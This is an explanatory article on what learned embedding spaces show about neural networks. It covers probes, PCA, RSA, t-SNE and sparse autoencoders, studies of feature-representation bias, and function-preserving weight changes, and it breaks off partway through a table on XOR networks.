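# What learned embedding spaces reveal about how neural networks work

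## Embeddings, readouts and the ways of studying them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. The list a layer produces for an input is that input's *embedding* at that layer. A list of numbers is also a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number, so the embeddings of a thousand photographs form a cloud of a thousand points. Researchers can then study which photographs lie close together and along which directions they differ.

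Researchers have long asked such questions. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman used a statistical summary of a small network's internal states to follow how they changed as the network processed a sentence word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The motive is much the same today, because people choose how a network learns but not what it learns, and the embeddings are an accessible trace of the result. Whether they are also a reliable guide to how the network works is harder to say, and depends a good deal on what "how it works" means.

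### From an input to an output

A classifier that sorts small colour photographs into cats, dogs and horses might receive each photograph as a vector x of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 by 32 pixels. The first layer multiplies x by a matrix of *weights*, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, for instance replacing every negative number with zero. Each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it. *Representation Learning*, a chapter of MIT course notes, explains that the weights stay fixed once training ends, while the embedding is different for each input.

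The vector in the last hidden layer is the *final embedding*, h(x). In a real classifier it may hold hundreds of numbers. Suppose here that it holds two, and that for one photograph h(x) = (2, 1). A single step remains, the *readout*: a matrix W with one row per class. The product W h(x) gives each class a score, which is the dot product of that class's row with the embedding (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results). If the rows are (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (−1, 0) for horse, the scores are 2, 1 and −2. The *softmax* function then turns scores s into probabilities p:

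pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

This gives 0.72 for cat, 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for horse, so the classifier answers "cat". The earlier layers can affect the answer only through the two numbers in h(x), which is why researchers study the final embedding so much.

Language models also have a set of vectors at the input. Text enters as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks each one up in a *token embedding table*, a learned list with one vector per token. The token "bank" has the same vector in that table whether the sentence is about rivers or money. Later layers mix in the context, so by the last hidden layer the two uses of "bank" have different embeddings. The readout of a language model, also called the *unembedding*, has a row for every token in the vocabulary and scores each as a candidate for the next token. The vectors in the token embedding table are weights,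 while the model computes the final embedding afresh for each text. The cases below cover both kinds of vector, because for each we can ask what a striking pattern shows about how the network works.

### What shapes the space

*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) describes the choices that go into building a network, four of which matter here. The *architecture* fixes which units can connect to which. A convolutional network applies the same feature detectors at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn to detect an eye separately in each corner. The *training objective* is the quantity that training tries to minimise or maximise, such as the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct label. The *learning rule* turns errors or activity into weight changes. This requires working out how much each weight contributed to an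 error, and ResNet-50, a popular image classifier, has over 23 million weights. The most widely used rule is backpropagation, which traces the error from the output back through the layers; an *optimizer* then sets the size of each weight change. The *data* are the examples on which the network trains.

A network's behaviour can depend on a small part of its training data. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of thousands of networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then fitted a model that predicts a network's output on a given test photograph from which training photographs the network saw. For about half the test photographs, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training examples (0.4% of the set) made the classification wrong, as did mislabelling 35. These results concern outputs, and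 Ilyas and colleagues chose the examples separately for each test photograph, so the results do not show how far the embeddings moved. Chance also matters, because training starts from random weights and two runs of the same recipe can produce networks that behave differently. A fair comparison of architectures or learning rules therefore needs several trained copies of each.

### One embedding, two functions

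A network might embed four inputs at the corners of a square. One readout uses only the first coordinate and outputs "yes" when it is positive. Another uses only the second.

| Input | Final embedding | Readout along first axis | Readout along second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, −1) | no | no |
| B | (−1, 1) | no | yes |
| C | (1, −1) | yes | no |
| D | (1, 1) | yes | yes |

The network with the first-axis readout groups A with B and C with D, while the one with the second-axis readout groups A with C and B with D. The two networks disagree on half their inputs even though their final embeddings are identical.

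An embedding might reveal three different things about a network. The first is what *information* the network has about the input. In the square example, both coordinates are present in both networks, including the one that the readout ignores. The second is the network's *function*, the map from inputs to outputs, although in the square example you also need the readout to determine it. The third is the *algorithm*, the steps by which the network computes its function. Different algorithms can compute the same function. A child can work out six times seven by recalling a table or by adding up six sevens, and you can't tell which from the answer, 42. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) connects the problem to the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows and the hardware that carries out the procedure.

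Inferring a network's embeddings from its function is not much safer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, note that if two networks differ in function, their embeddings must differ at some layer, unless the readouts account for the whole difference (as they do on the square). But two networks with the same function may have quite dissimilar embeddings. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate state contains the information in an unreadable form, which proves that systematic computation does not require readable intermediate states. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits may push real networks towards plainer formats.

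### How researchers read the space

For *Embedding Projector*, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) interviewed engineers and researchers at Google about what they wanted from embeddings. Many wanted to inspect a point's *nearest neighbours*, the embeddings at the smallest distance from it. In a space of songs, "Stairway to Heaven" should be near "Whole Lotta Love" but not near "Let It Go" from *Frozen*. This check is sensible, but it assumes that points close together in the space are also similar in the way that matters for the output. On the square, A is equally close to B and C, and the readout determines which of them it is grouped with.

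Many people measure closeness by *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It compares only direction, while a readout also depends on the embedding's length. If the photograph's embedding doubles from (2, 1) to (4, 2), the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings is 1, but the probability of "cat" rises from 0.72 to 0.88. Ignoring length can be a serious limitation for models that score by dot product.

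*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the directions in which the cloud of points spreads most. It subtracts the average embedding from every point, finds the direction with the largest variance, then the direction at right angles to it with the largest remaining variance, and so on. A plot of the first two components shows a space with hundreds of dimensions in just two. PCA assumes that directions with large variance are the important ones. If the square is stretched threefold along its first axis, so that the corners lie at (±3, ±1), the first component accounts for 90% of the variance, but the second-axis readout still sorts the inputs exactly as before. PCA can miss features in trained networks in much the same way.

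Two-dimensional maps made with t-SNE or UMAP distort the embedding space to keep each point's close neighbours close on the page. Using them assumes that one wants to see neighbourhoods. The distance between two far-apart clusters on the map means little.

Smilkov and colleagues also found people looking for meaningful directions, and they caution that the individual axes of an embedding usually have no meaning. A *linear probe* is a systematic way to look for a direction. The researcher leaves the network unchanged, collects embeddings of inputs for which some property is known, fits a linear formula w · h(x) + b that predicts the property, and tests its accuracy on new inputs. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the wider family, which includes nonlinear probes. Suppose the property is whether the two coordinates on the square have the same sign, which is true of A and D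 and false of B and C. No straight line separates the pairs, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four right, although the sign of the coordinates' product gives the answer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, however, that a more powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing structure that was already there.

A successful probe shows that information is available, but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe for the second coordinate succeeds perfectly on the network that reads only the first. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, distinguishes three possible claims about a feature. A feature has weak decodability if a probe works on inputs like those it trained on. It has strong decodability if the same probe, without retraining, still works after the researchers change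 the aspects of the input that the feature depends on. Neither establishes steerability, which requires the model to use the signal in its decisions.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares two systems without matching up their coordinates, which is useful when one has 500 units and the other 2,000, or when one is a brain. For N inputs, the researcher computes each system's *similarity matrix*, an N-by-N table whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product h(xᵢ) · h(xⱼ). The score is the correlation between the two tables, counting each pair of inputs once. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) work with brain recordings. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, they use distances instead of dot products and recommend correlating ranks, to avoid assuming that the two sets of distances are proportional.

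RSA assumes that the pattern of similarities is what matters. This assumption fails on the square in two ways. The networks with different readouts have the same similarity matrix, so RSA gives them a perfect score of 1 even though their outputs differ on half the inputs. The square and its stretched version, each with the second-axis readout, compute the same function, but an ordinary correlation of their dot products is 0.59.

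Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore such stretching. Klabunde and colleagues report one argument that it should, because a subsequent linear layer can undo any invertible linear change without altering what the network does. Critics reply that training is sensitive to these changes, and that a measure that ignores them all treats very different embeddings as equivalent when there are more dimensions than inputs. They prefer measures that ignore only rotations and reflections, which leave every dot product unchanged.

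*Sparse autoencoders* search for many directions at once, with no property specified in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes an embedding h and learns to rebuild it as a weighted sum of directions from a long learned list, under a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each direction, or feature, and give it a label such as "French text". The method assumes that an embedding is a sum of a few such parts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, stress that the list is not unique, because autoencoders trained separately on the same network can learn different individual features that still span the same broader subspaces. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which the features do not consistently outperform simple linear methods at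 probing.

All these methods leave the running network unchanged. An *intervention* changes an embedding inside it and checks whether the output changes. It can remove a component (ablation), replace it with its value on another input (patching), or add a chosen direction (steering). On the square, flipping the sign of B's second coordinate does not change the answer of the network with the first-axis readout, but it reverses the answer of the other network. The probe could not reveal this difference because it does not use the network's own readout. Lampinen and colleagues therefore call a pattern a representation only if the expected content can be reliably decoded from it and changing it changes behaviour in the expected way.

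Interventions can also mislead. Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does, and give the example of the zebra finch. Briefly silencing one region of the bird's brain immediately disrupts its singing, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The brief silencing also disrupts regions downstream, so its effect overstates what the silenced region contributes. In language models, removing one of the components that move information between tokens can understate its contribution, because later components partly make up for the loss. The results of patching also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the input and which output measure they use.

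Researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose which features to intervene on, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, so they may never test a feature that those methods miss.

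## A small network trained on one easy and one hard feature

On the four-point square, both coordinates were equally prominent and the readout determined which one mattered. In trained networks, two features can matter equally to the output and still take up very different amounts of the embedding. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks on features they had designed, so they knew what each network computed and could check conclusions drawn from its embeddings against that.

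### The experiment

Each input is a list of several dozen zeros and ones, and the network answers two yes-or-no questions about it through two separate outputs. The easy feature is the value of a single bit, A. The hard feature depends on four other bits:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The hard feature is 1 when an odd number of the four bits are 1. Flipping any one of them changes the feature's value, so knowing only three of them doesn't help predict it. The remaining input bits are noise.

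The network has four hidden layers, and its final embedding has 64 dimensions. After training on 4,096 examples, it classified both features perfectly on new inputs. The two features are statistically independent and each has its own output, so both contribute equally to what the network does.

To measure how much of the embedding each feature takes up, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the embedding from the feature. (A linear probe does the reverse.) If the feature f is coded as +1 or −1 and the average embedding is subtracted from every h(x), the share of variance that the feature explains is

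R² = 1 − (average of ‖w f(x) − h(x)‖²) / (average of ‖h(x)‖²)

where w is the best-fitting vector. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues put the figure at over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. For a feature that splits the inputs in half, explained variance is proportional to the squared distance between the average "yes" embedding and the average "no" embedding. A tenfold gap in variance therefore means that the two averages for the hard feature lie about a third as far apart as those for the easy one. Training has produced something like the stretched square. The readout copes by giving more weight to the shorter direction, and a linear probe would succeed on both features, since the readout is itself a linear classifier.

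Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network uses both directions by shifting its embeddings. For each feature, they took the difference between the embeddings that the regression predicts for "yes" and "no", and added or subtracted multiples of it. Shifts along the easy direction flipped every easy answer and no hard ones. Shifts along the hard direction flipped every hard answer, and changed easy ones only when the shift was extremely large. Hard answers flipped after smaller shifts than easy answers did, consistent with the shorter distance between the average embeddings for a hard "yes" and a hard "no".

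### What the usual methods find

On a plot of the first two principal components, the embeddings form two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature has no visible effect. Someone who saw only this plot could reasonably conclude that the network does something very simple. In the networks that Lampinen and colleagues plotted, the hard feature appeared on the third component, and each additional easy feature moved it one component later, to the sixth when there were four easy features. When they passed only the first few components of one network's embeddings to the readout, two were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. For larger models, Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than most other methods in recent benchmarks of steering and concept detection, although it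 can beat sparse autoencoders at some localisation tasks.

Regression is misleading in the same way. A researcher who ranks candidate features by the variance they explain will put the hard one far down the list, even though it determines half the outputs. Looking at units one at a time doesn't help much, because most of the 64 units respond to the easy feature, and even those that carry information about the hard one tend to vary more with the easy one. A researcher who labelled each unit by its strongest response would rarely use the hard feature as a label.

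RSA exaggerates the imbalance, and a simplified calculation shows why. Code both features as +1 or −1, and suppose that the embedding of input i is aEᵢ along one direction and bHᵢ along another at right angles to it. The dot product for inputs i and j is then

a²EᵢEⱼ + b²HᵢHⱼ

If a² = 10 and b² = 1, matching the ratio of 50% to 5%, the easy term has 100 times the variance of the hard term across the similarity matrix. This matrix has a correlation of 0.995 with the matrix from a network that represents only the easy feature, and 0.10 with the matrix from one that represents only the hard feature.

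Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, had already found this pattern in trained networks. A network trained to report both features had embeddings very similar to those of networks that relied on the easy one. In the later experiments, networks trained only on the hard task did not look especially similar to each other. Lampinen and colleagues also describe networks trained on several hard tasks that looked more like networks trained on easy tasks with the same input bits than like others trained on exactly the same hard tasks. Switching to cosine distances or rank correlations made little difference. These results make it harder to use RSA to decide whether two networks, or a network and a brain, compute the same thing.

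High variance can also be misleading, because it may reflect little about the content of the input. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten language models and found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. This variance comes from a few extremely large values, concentrated at a few token positions, that attract the model's attention and can be much the same whatever the text. A sparse autoencoder that reconstructs this direction scores well almost regardless of how it reconstructs the rest. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Delisle and Tan then removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, which cut the error in the remaining directions by about a third.

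### Why the easy feature dominates

Learning order is part of the explanation. A linear probe recovers the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the final embeddings of an untrained network, and the network learns this feature almost as soon as training starts. The hard feature takes much longer. The easy feature's variance keeps growing long after the network has learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature is improving fastest.

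To separate the effect of learning order from that of difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap between the two features, but the easy feature still soon overtook the hard one.

They also varied how common each feature was. A feature that was "yes" for 10% of inputs explained less variance than an equally difficult one that was "yes" for 50%, although the network classified both perfectly. They suggest that networks learn common features earlier because those features drive more of the weight updates. Some of this gap follows from how explained variance is calculated. If a share p of the inputs is "yes", the feature's explained variance is p(1 − p) times the squared distance between the average "yes" and "no" representations. At the same distance, the rare feature would explain 36%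 as much variance as the common one.

The other part of the explanation is that networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which produce different embeddings. For example, XOR is 1 when exactly one of two bits, X and Y, is 1. One network might compute "X or Y" and "X and Y", then subtract the second from the first. Another might compute "X but not Y" and "Y but not X", then add them.

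| X, Y | XOR | Embedding 1: (X or Y, X and Y) | Embedding 2: (X but not Y, Y but not X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Embedding 1 puts the two mixed inputs at the same point, and embedding 2 does the same with the two matching inputs. Each discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no transformation, even a nonlinear one, can turn one into the other. Once the average embedding is subtracted, their similarity matrices correlate at −1, the lowest possible RSA score, even though both networks compute XOR. The value of XOR explains only a third of the variance in either embedding, although both contain only steps towards computing it. A linear feature doesn't have this problem, because all the natural ways of representing it are linear transformations of one another.

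Lampinen and colleagues tested this second cause by replacing the hard feature in the regression with 16 yes-or-no indicators, one for each possible pattern of its four bits. Any function of the four bits is a linear function of these indicators, so the regression also captures intermediate steps that depend only on those bits. A large gap remained in networks trained on both features at once, but it disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the results slightly favored the hard feature.

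Together, the two causes account for most of the bias in these networks. However, the 16-pattern measure favors the hard feature. Even in an untrained network, the 16 patterns explain more variance than the easy feature does, so some of the variance attributed to the hard feature may reflect input information that has passed through the layers.

### Other networks and training recipes

Among simple networks like this one, deeper ones had larger gaps and width made little difference. Every optimizer Lampinen and colleagues tried gave a similar gap without *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training. With dropout, plain stochastic gradient descent and AdaGrad preserved the gap, but with Adam and most of the others it could vanish or become a bias towards the hard feature by the end of training. The easy feature still dominated earlier in training, when these networks already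 classified the hard one well. *Representation biases* says the bias generally persists across optimizers and dropout, which slightly overstates these results.

In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, simpler features again explained more variance just before the readout, and dropout did not change this. Features that came earlier in the model's output also explained more variance. But the pattern depends on the layer. In transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, the type of the first bracket dominated just before the readout, while the maximum nesting depth dominated at the end of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the input.

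Image classifiers were less predictable. Convolutional networks trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape favoured colour, the easiest of the three. ResNets, which have shortcut connections that skip layers, favoured shape, although they also learned colour first. When the images contained three objects instead of one and the labels had only two values, the ResNets favoured colour and texture. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming that easy features always take up more of the representation.

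These results come from small networks trained on artificial tasks. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) studied 10,000 features in the final embedding of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet photographs. They counted a feature as simple if a linear probe could recover it from early layers. Simple features emerged earlier in training, which fits the small-network results. Complex features also tended to matter less to the classifier's decisions, whereas Lampinen and colleagues had made their features equally important by design. Focusing on simple features in an ordinary network may therefore miss less than the 50-to-5 example suggests, but Fel and colleagues found that complex features still contribute.

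### Clusters that are barely in the data

t-SNE made the hard feature easier to see than PCA did. With one easy feature, the maps separated the inputs by both features, though with four easy features the hard one was difficult to spot without labels. But t-SNE can also show clear clusters where the data have almost none, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, demonstrate.

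t-SNE begins by turning distances into neighbour probabilities. For each point i, the probability of picking point j as its neighbour is

P(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all points except i. The method sets the width σᵢ so that each point has roughly a chosen number of effective neighbours. It then arranges points on the page so that a similar formula for page distances gives similar probabilities.

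Adding the same constant C to every squared distance in the data multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. The probabilities, and therefore the map, stay the same. For example, if points in the same cluster are at distance 1 and points in different clusters are at distance 3, the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 makes them 1,001 and 1,009, which correspond to distances of about 31.64 and 31.76. The clusters are now barely separated in the data, but t-SNE draws the same map. With enough dimensions, a dataset with these distances always exists.

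Bergam and colleagues tried this on measurements of 2,638 blood cells. They built an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters, and its t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from the original's. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both datasets, but in different positions. The impostor kept the order of each point's neighbours from nearest to farthest, so the maps correctly showed which points were closest to each other but misrepresented how much closer they were.

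In another test, Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by no more than 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE produced very different maps. They chose these changes deliberately, so the test doesn't show how often such maps arise by accident. However, distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, and t-SNE is least stable when they are.

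The problem does occur with embeddings from trained networks. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) describes a test in which a ResNet-18 trained only on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 was given pictures of textures. The t-SNE map placed some of the textures inside tidy clusters of deer, trucks or cars. In the original embedding space, those points lay between the other textures and the CIFAR-10 images.

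Biologists use these maps heavily but disagree about how useful they are. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts the data so badly that the maps are counterproductive for exploration. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, agree that the maps do not preserve distances, but reply that they can still preserve useful information about neighbourhoods and classes. The impostor experiment is compatible with both views. A map can suggest groups to look for, but researchers need to measure the separation between them in the original space.

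### Encrypted computation and the case for studying embeddings

Both XOR embeddings are easy to read once you know what to look for, but the intermediate states of homomorphic encryption are unreadable without a secret key. A very simple version hides each of the hard feature's four bits by adding a secret random bit to it, modulo 2. Without the secret bits, the four results look random. A computer can still add them modulo 2, which gives the hard feature plus the sum of the secret bits. Anyone who has the secret bits can subtract their sum to recover the hard feature. If every input gets new secret bits, a probe trained on the encrypted values will do no better than chance.

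This trick handles only addition. Full homomorphic schemes, which date from 2009, can carry out any algebraic circuit on encrypted data. Each step produces a new encrypted state, which decrypts to the value the ordinary computation would have at that point. Lampinen and colleagues also conclude from this that a system can combine parts systematically even if its internal states do not visibly consist of those parts.

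They still defend the study of embeddings. The easy feature does control one of the network's outputs, and the network trained on both tasks resembles the one trained on the easy task because the two share a computation. PCA and RSA results correctly reflect these facts, but it is a mistake to conclude from them that the networks compute nothing else.

A feature's variance affects both how large a push is needed to flip an answer and what later classifiers learn. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's embeddings, with labels that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. One could therefore object that "bias" is the wrong word for a real property of the network. Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this objection, but answer that the property still biases the conclusions people draw.

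A measure that ignored variance would not solve the problem, because it would give equal weight to all 64 dimensions of the final embedding, when at most two of them can affect the network's two outputs. Lampinen and colleagues instead recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and then checking which parts the known features explain. This works well in the small network, because the easy feature clearly cannot explain the second output. It is much harder in a language model, where nobody has a full list of the features to look for.

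## Two-layer networks that compute the same function with different embeddings

In the network with one easy and one hard feature, the easy one took up about ten times as much variance, although both mattered equally to the output. The function did not require this imbalance. Stretching the embeddings along the hard feature's direction, and shrinking the readout's weights on that direction to match, could make the two variances equal without changing any output. Such a change, which alters a network's embeddings but not its function, is *function-preserving*. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives an exact account of how much the embeddings can vary under such changes in a very simple kind of network.

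### Changing the embeddings but not the outputs

Their network has two layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them, so it is *linear*. An input x has the embedding h = W₁x, and the output is W₂h = W₂W₁x. Because the two matrices multiply into one, the network can compute only what a single matrix could. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so networks with different embeddings can compute the same function.

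To get from one pair to another, take any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁ and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same, because

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

but every embedding changes from h to Qh. For example, let Q have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), so that Q⁻¹ has rows (1, −2) and (0, 1).

| | Original network | Changed network |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W₁ | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 2) and (0, 1) |
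| Rows of W₂ | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, −4) and (0, 1) |
| Embedding of input A = (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Embedding of input B = (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Cosine similarity of A and B | 0 | 0.89 |
| Output for A | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Output for B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The two networks give identical outputs for every possible input, but someone who saw only their embeddings would think that the original network treats A and B as unrelated and that the changed one treats them as nearly the same. The final embedding of a softmax classifier can be changed in the same way without affecting its probabilities, since they depend only on the scores W₂h.

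Rotations and reflections don't change the similarity matrix, but other choices of Q can change it a lot. Conversely, keeping W₁ and replacing W₂ can change the function without changing the embeddings, as on the four-point square. Function and embeddings can each vary while the other stays fixed, which psychologists and neuroscientists call a *double dissociation*.

### Four classes of optimal solution

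Training adjusts the weights to minimize error on the training data. Braun and colleagues derived a formula for all pairs of weight matrices that reach the minimum, assuming the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. They call any such pair a *general* solution.

General solutions have more freedom than Q provides, because inputs often contain information that doesn't matter. Suppose one input number varies during training but doesn't affect the target, and another is always zero. A general solution can copy the irrelevant number into the embedding, as long as the readout cancels it out. It can assign any weights to the number that is always zero, because those weights don't affect the output during training.

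Solutions in the other three classes also minimize some further quantity. In the table, X is the matrix whose columns are the training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Class of solution | Quantity it minimises | Do the training data fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General | none | no |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | no |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | yes |
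| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | yes |

A least-squares solution keeps the combined map W₂W₁ as small as possible, so the input number that was always zero has no effect on the output. This restricts only the product of the two matrices, and Q cancels out of that product, so the embeddings of the training inputs can vary as much as they can in general solutions.

Both minimum-norm classes penalise the two layers separately, so they also penalise stretching. For example, a single path through the network might have incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, whose product must be 4. The sum a² + b² is 8 if both weights are 2, but 17 if a is 4 and b is 1. In the two-by-two example, the original network has the minimum weight norm, and its squared weights add up to 10, compared with 30 for the changed network. Only rotations and reflections keep the norm at its minimum, so the similarity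 matrix is fixed.

However, the two minimum-norm classes generally have different similarity matrices. With minimum representation norm, the matrix depends only on the outputs for the training inputs. Multiplying it by itself gives the table of dot products between those outputs. With minimum weight norm, the matrix also depends on the similarities between the inputs. The two matrices have the same pattern if the input numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally.

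Braun and colleagues call embeddings *task-specific* if the training data determine their similarity matrix, and *task-agnostic* if the matrix depends on which of the equivalent sets of weights the network has.

### A hierarchy, an elephant and random walks

To illustrate the difference, they used a task with 16 items. Each item's input was a random vector, and its target was a list of 31 yes-or-no answers that placed the item in a hierarchy. For example, a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not an animal or a tree. The network had 16 hidden units, so the embeddings of the 16 items formed a 16-by-16 grid of numbers.

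Braun and colleagues found optimal weights for which this grid was a picture of an elephant. The similarity matrix had plenty of structure but did not reflect the hierarchy. In the minimum-norm solutions, the grid looked like random noise. But the similarity matrix for minimum representation norm clearly showed the hierarchy, with closer items being more similar. The matrix for minimum weight norm showed the hierarchy mixed with chance similarities between the random inputs. Looking at individual units would have been misleading in both cases.

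They then moved networks randomly among equivalent solutions to a small regression task. For the least-squares networks, each step added noise to the weights and then trained them back to the minimum. For the minimum-norm networks, each step rotated the embeddings. With minimum representation norm, each step also changed the weights on input directions that the training data did not cover. RSA scores involving a least-squares network fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between minimum-norm networks stayed constant, but a network with minimum weight norm and one with minimum representation norm did not match perfectly even if they computed the same function.

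Neuroscientists often use *linear predictivity* instead, which measures how well a regression on one system's embeddings predicts another's. Sharing a function raised these scores only slightly on average, and the class of solution mattered more. Least-squares networks predicted other networks well, even ones that computed different functions, because their embeddings retained input information irrelevant to the task. Minimum-norm networks had discarded that information, so they predicted least-squares networks badly.

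A linear probe trained at the start of a random walk soon stopped working, although the network's outputs never changed. In animals, neural responses to a stimulus can similarly drift while behaviour stays stable. Braun and colleagues point out that such drift need not mean that the function is changing. However, their random walks show only which solutions are possible, not which ones a network or a brain is likely to learn.

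### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Many embeddings work equally well, so it is puzzling that networks and brains so often have ones that reflect the task. In linear networks, better generalisation cannot explain this, because the output for a new input depends only on the product W₂W₁. Optimal solutions can differ in how well they generalise, but only through input directions that never varied in training, which do not affect the embeddings of the training data.

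For the same reason, robustness to noisy inputs fails as an explanation. If the noise in each input number has variance σ², the expected squared error rises by σ²‖W₂W₁‖². In the two-by-two example, this is 17σ² for both networks. Least-squares solutions minimize this increase, and they can have almost any embeddings.

Noise in the weights is different because each layer affects how much damage it does. The readout multiplies its weights by the embedding, so errors in W₂ matter more if the embeddings are long. Errors in W₁ pass through the readout and matter more if the readout weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the added error is proportional to

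‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

plus a constant, which is exactly the quantity that minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise. Suppose every weight in the two-by-two example receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average squared error over A and B is then 0.10 in the original network and 0.30 in the changed one.

Braun and colleagues suggest that different systems may have similar embeddings because something made them robust to noise in their weights, either directly or by favoring small weights. The similarity would then come from how the systems learned rather than from what they compute.

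### From linear to nonlinear networks

Most networks apply a nonlinear function between W₁ and W₂, often *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Mixing two units before a ReLU isn't the same as mixing them afterwards, so the Q trick no longer works in general.

The embeddings can still vary widely. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the embeddings of 1,024 training images, set side by side, formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping every training image's predicted class the same. This condition is weaker than preserving the function, since the output scores and the predictions for new images could change. But they also made the similarity matrix task-agnostic using only changes that preserve every output exactly.

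*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of the changes that leave the function exactly the same reduces to three operations. *Addition* inserts a unit whose readout weight is zero, or a group of units whose contributions cancel. *Duplication* copies a unit and divides its readout weight among the copies. *Scaling* multiplies a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divides its readout weight by the same number.

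Each entry of the similarity matrix is the dot product of two embeddings, a sum with one term per unit. Adding a unit therefore adds a term, while duplicating or scaling units changes the weights of existing terms. Theiss and colleagues distinguish *essential* terms, which come from features the function needs, from *auxiliary* terms that can be present or absent.

### The XOR networks

They illustrated this with XOR, with the two bits coded as −1 and 1. They trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU units each, starting from random weights, and 296 reached almost zero error. These fell into six types, which form two families. In one family (140 networks), the output depends only on the difference between the inputs, u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2. In the other (156 networks), it depends only on their sum, v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. The families agree on the four training inputs but not at their center, (0, 0), where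 the difference family outputs "no" and the sum family outputs "yes".

One network from each family, with a positive output meaning "yes", is

difference network: 2 ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + √2) + 1/√2

sum network: ReLU(v + √2) − 2 ReLU(v) − 1/√2

| Input | XOR | Embedding in the difference network | Embedding in the sum network |
|---|---|---|---|
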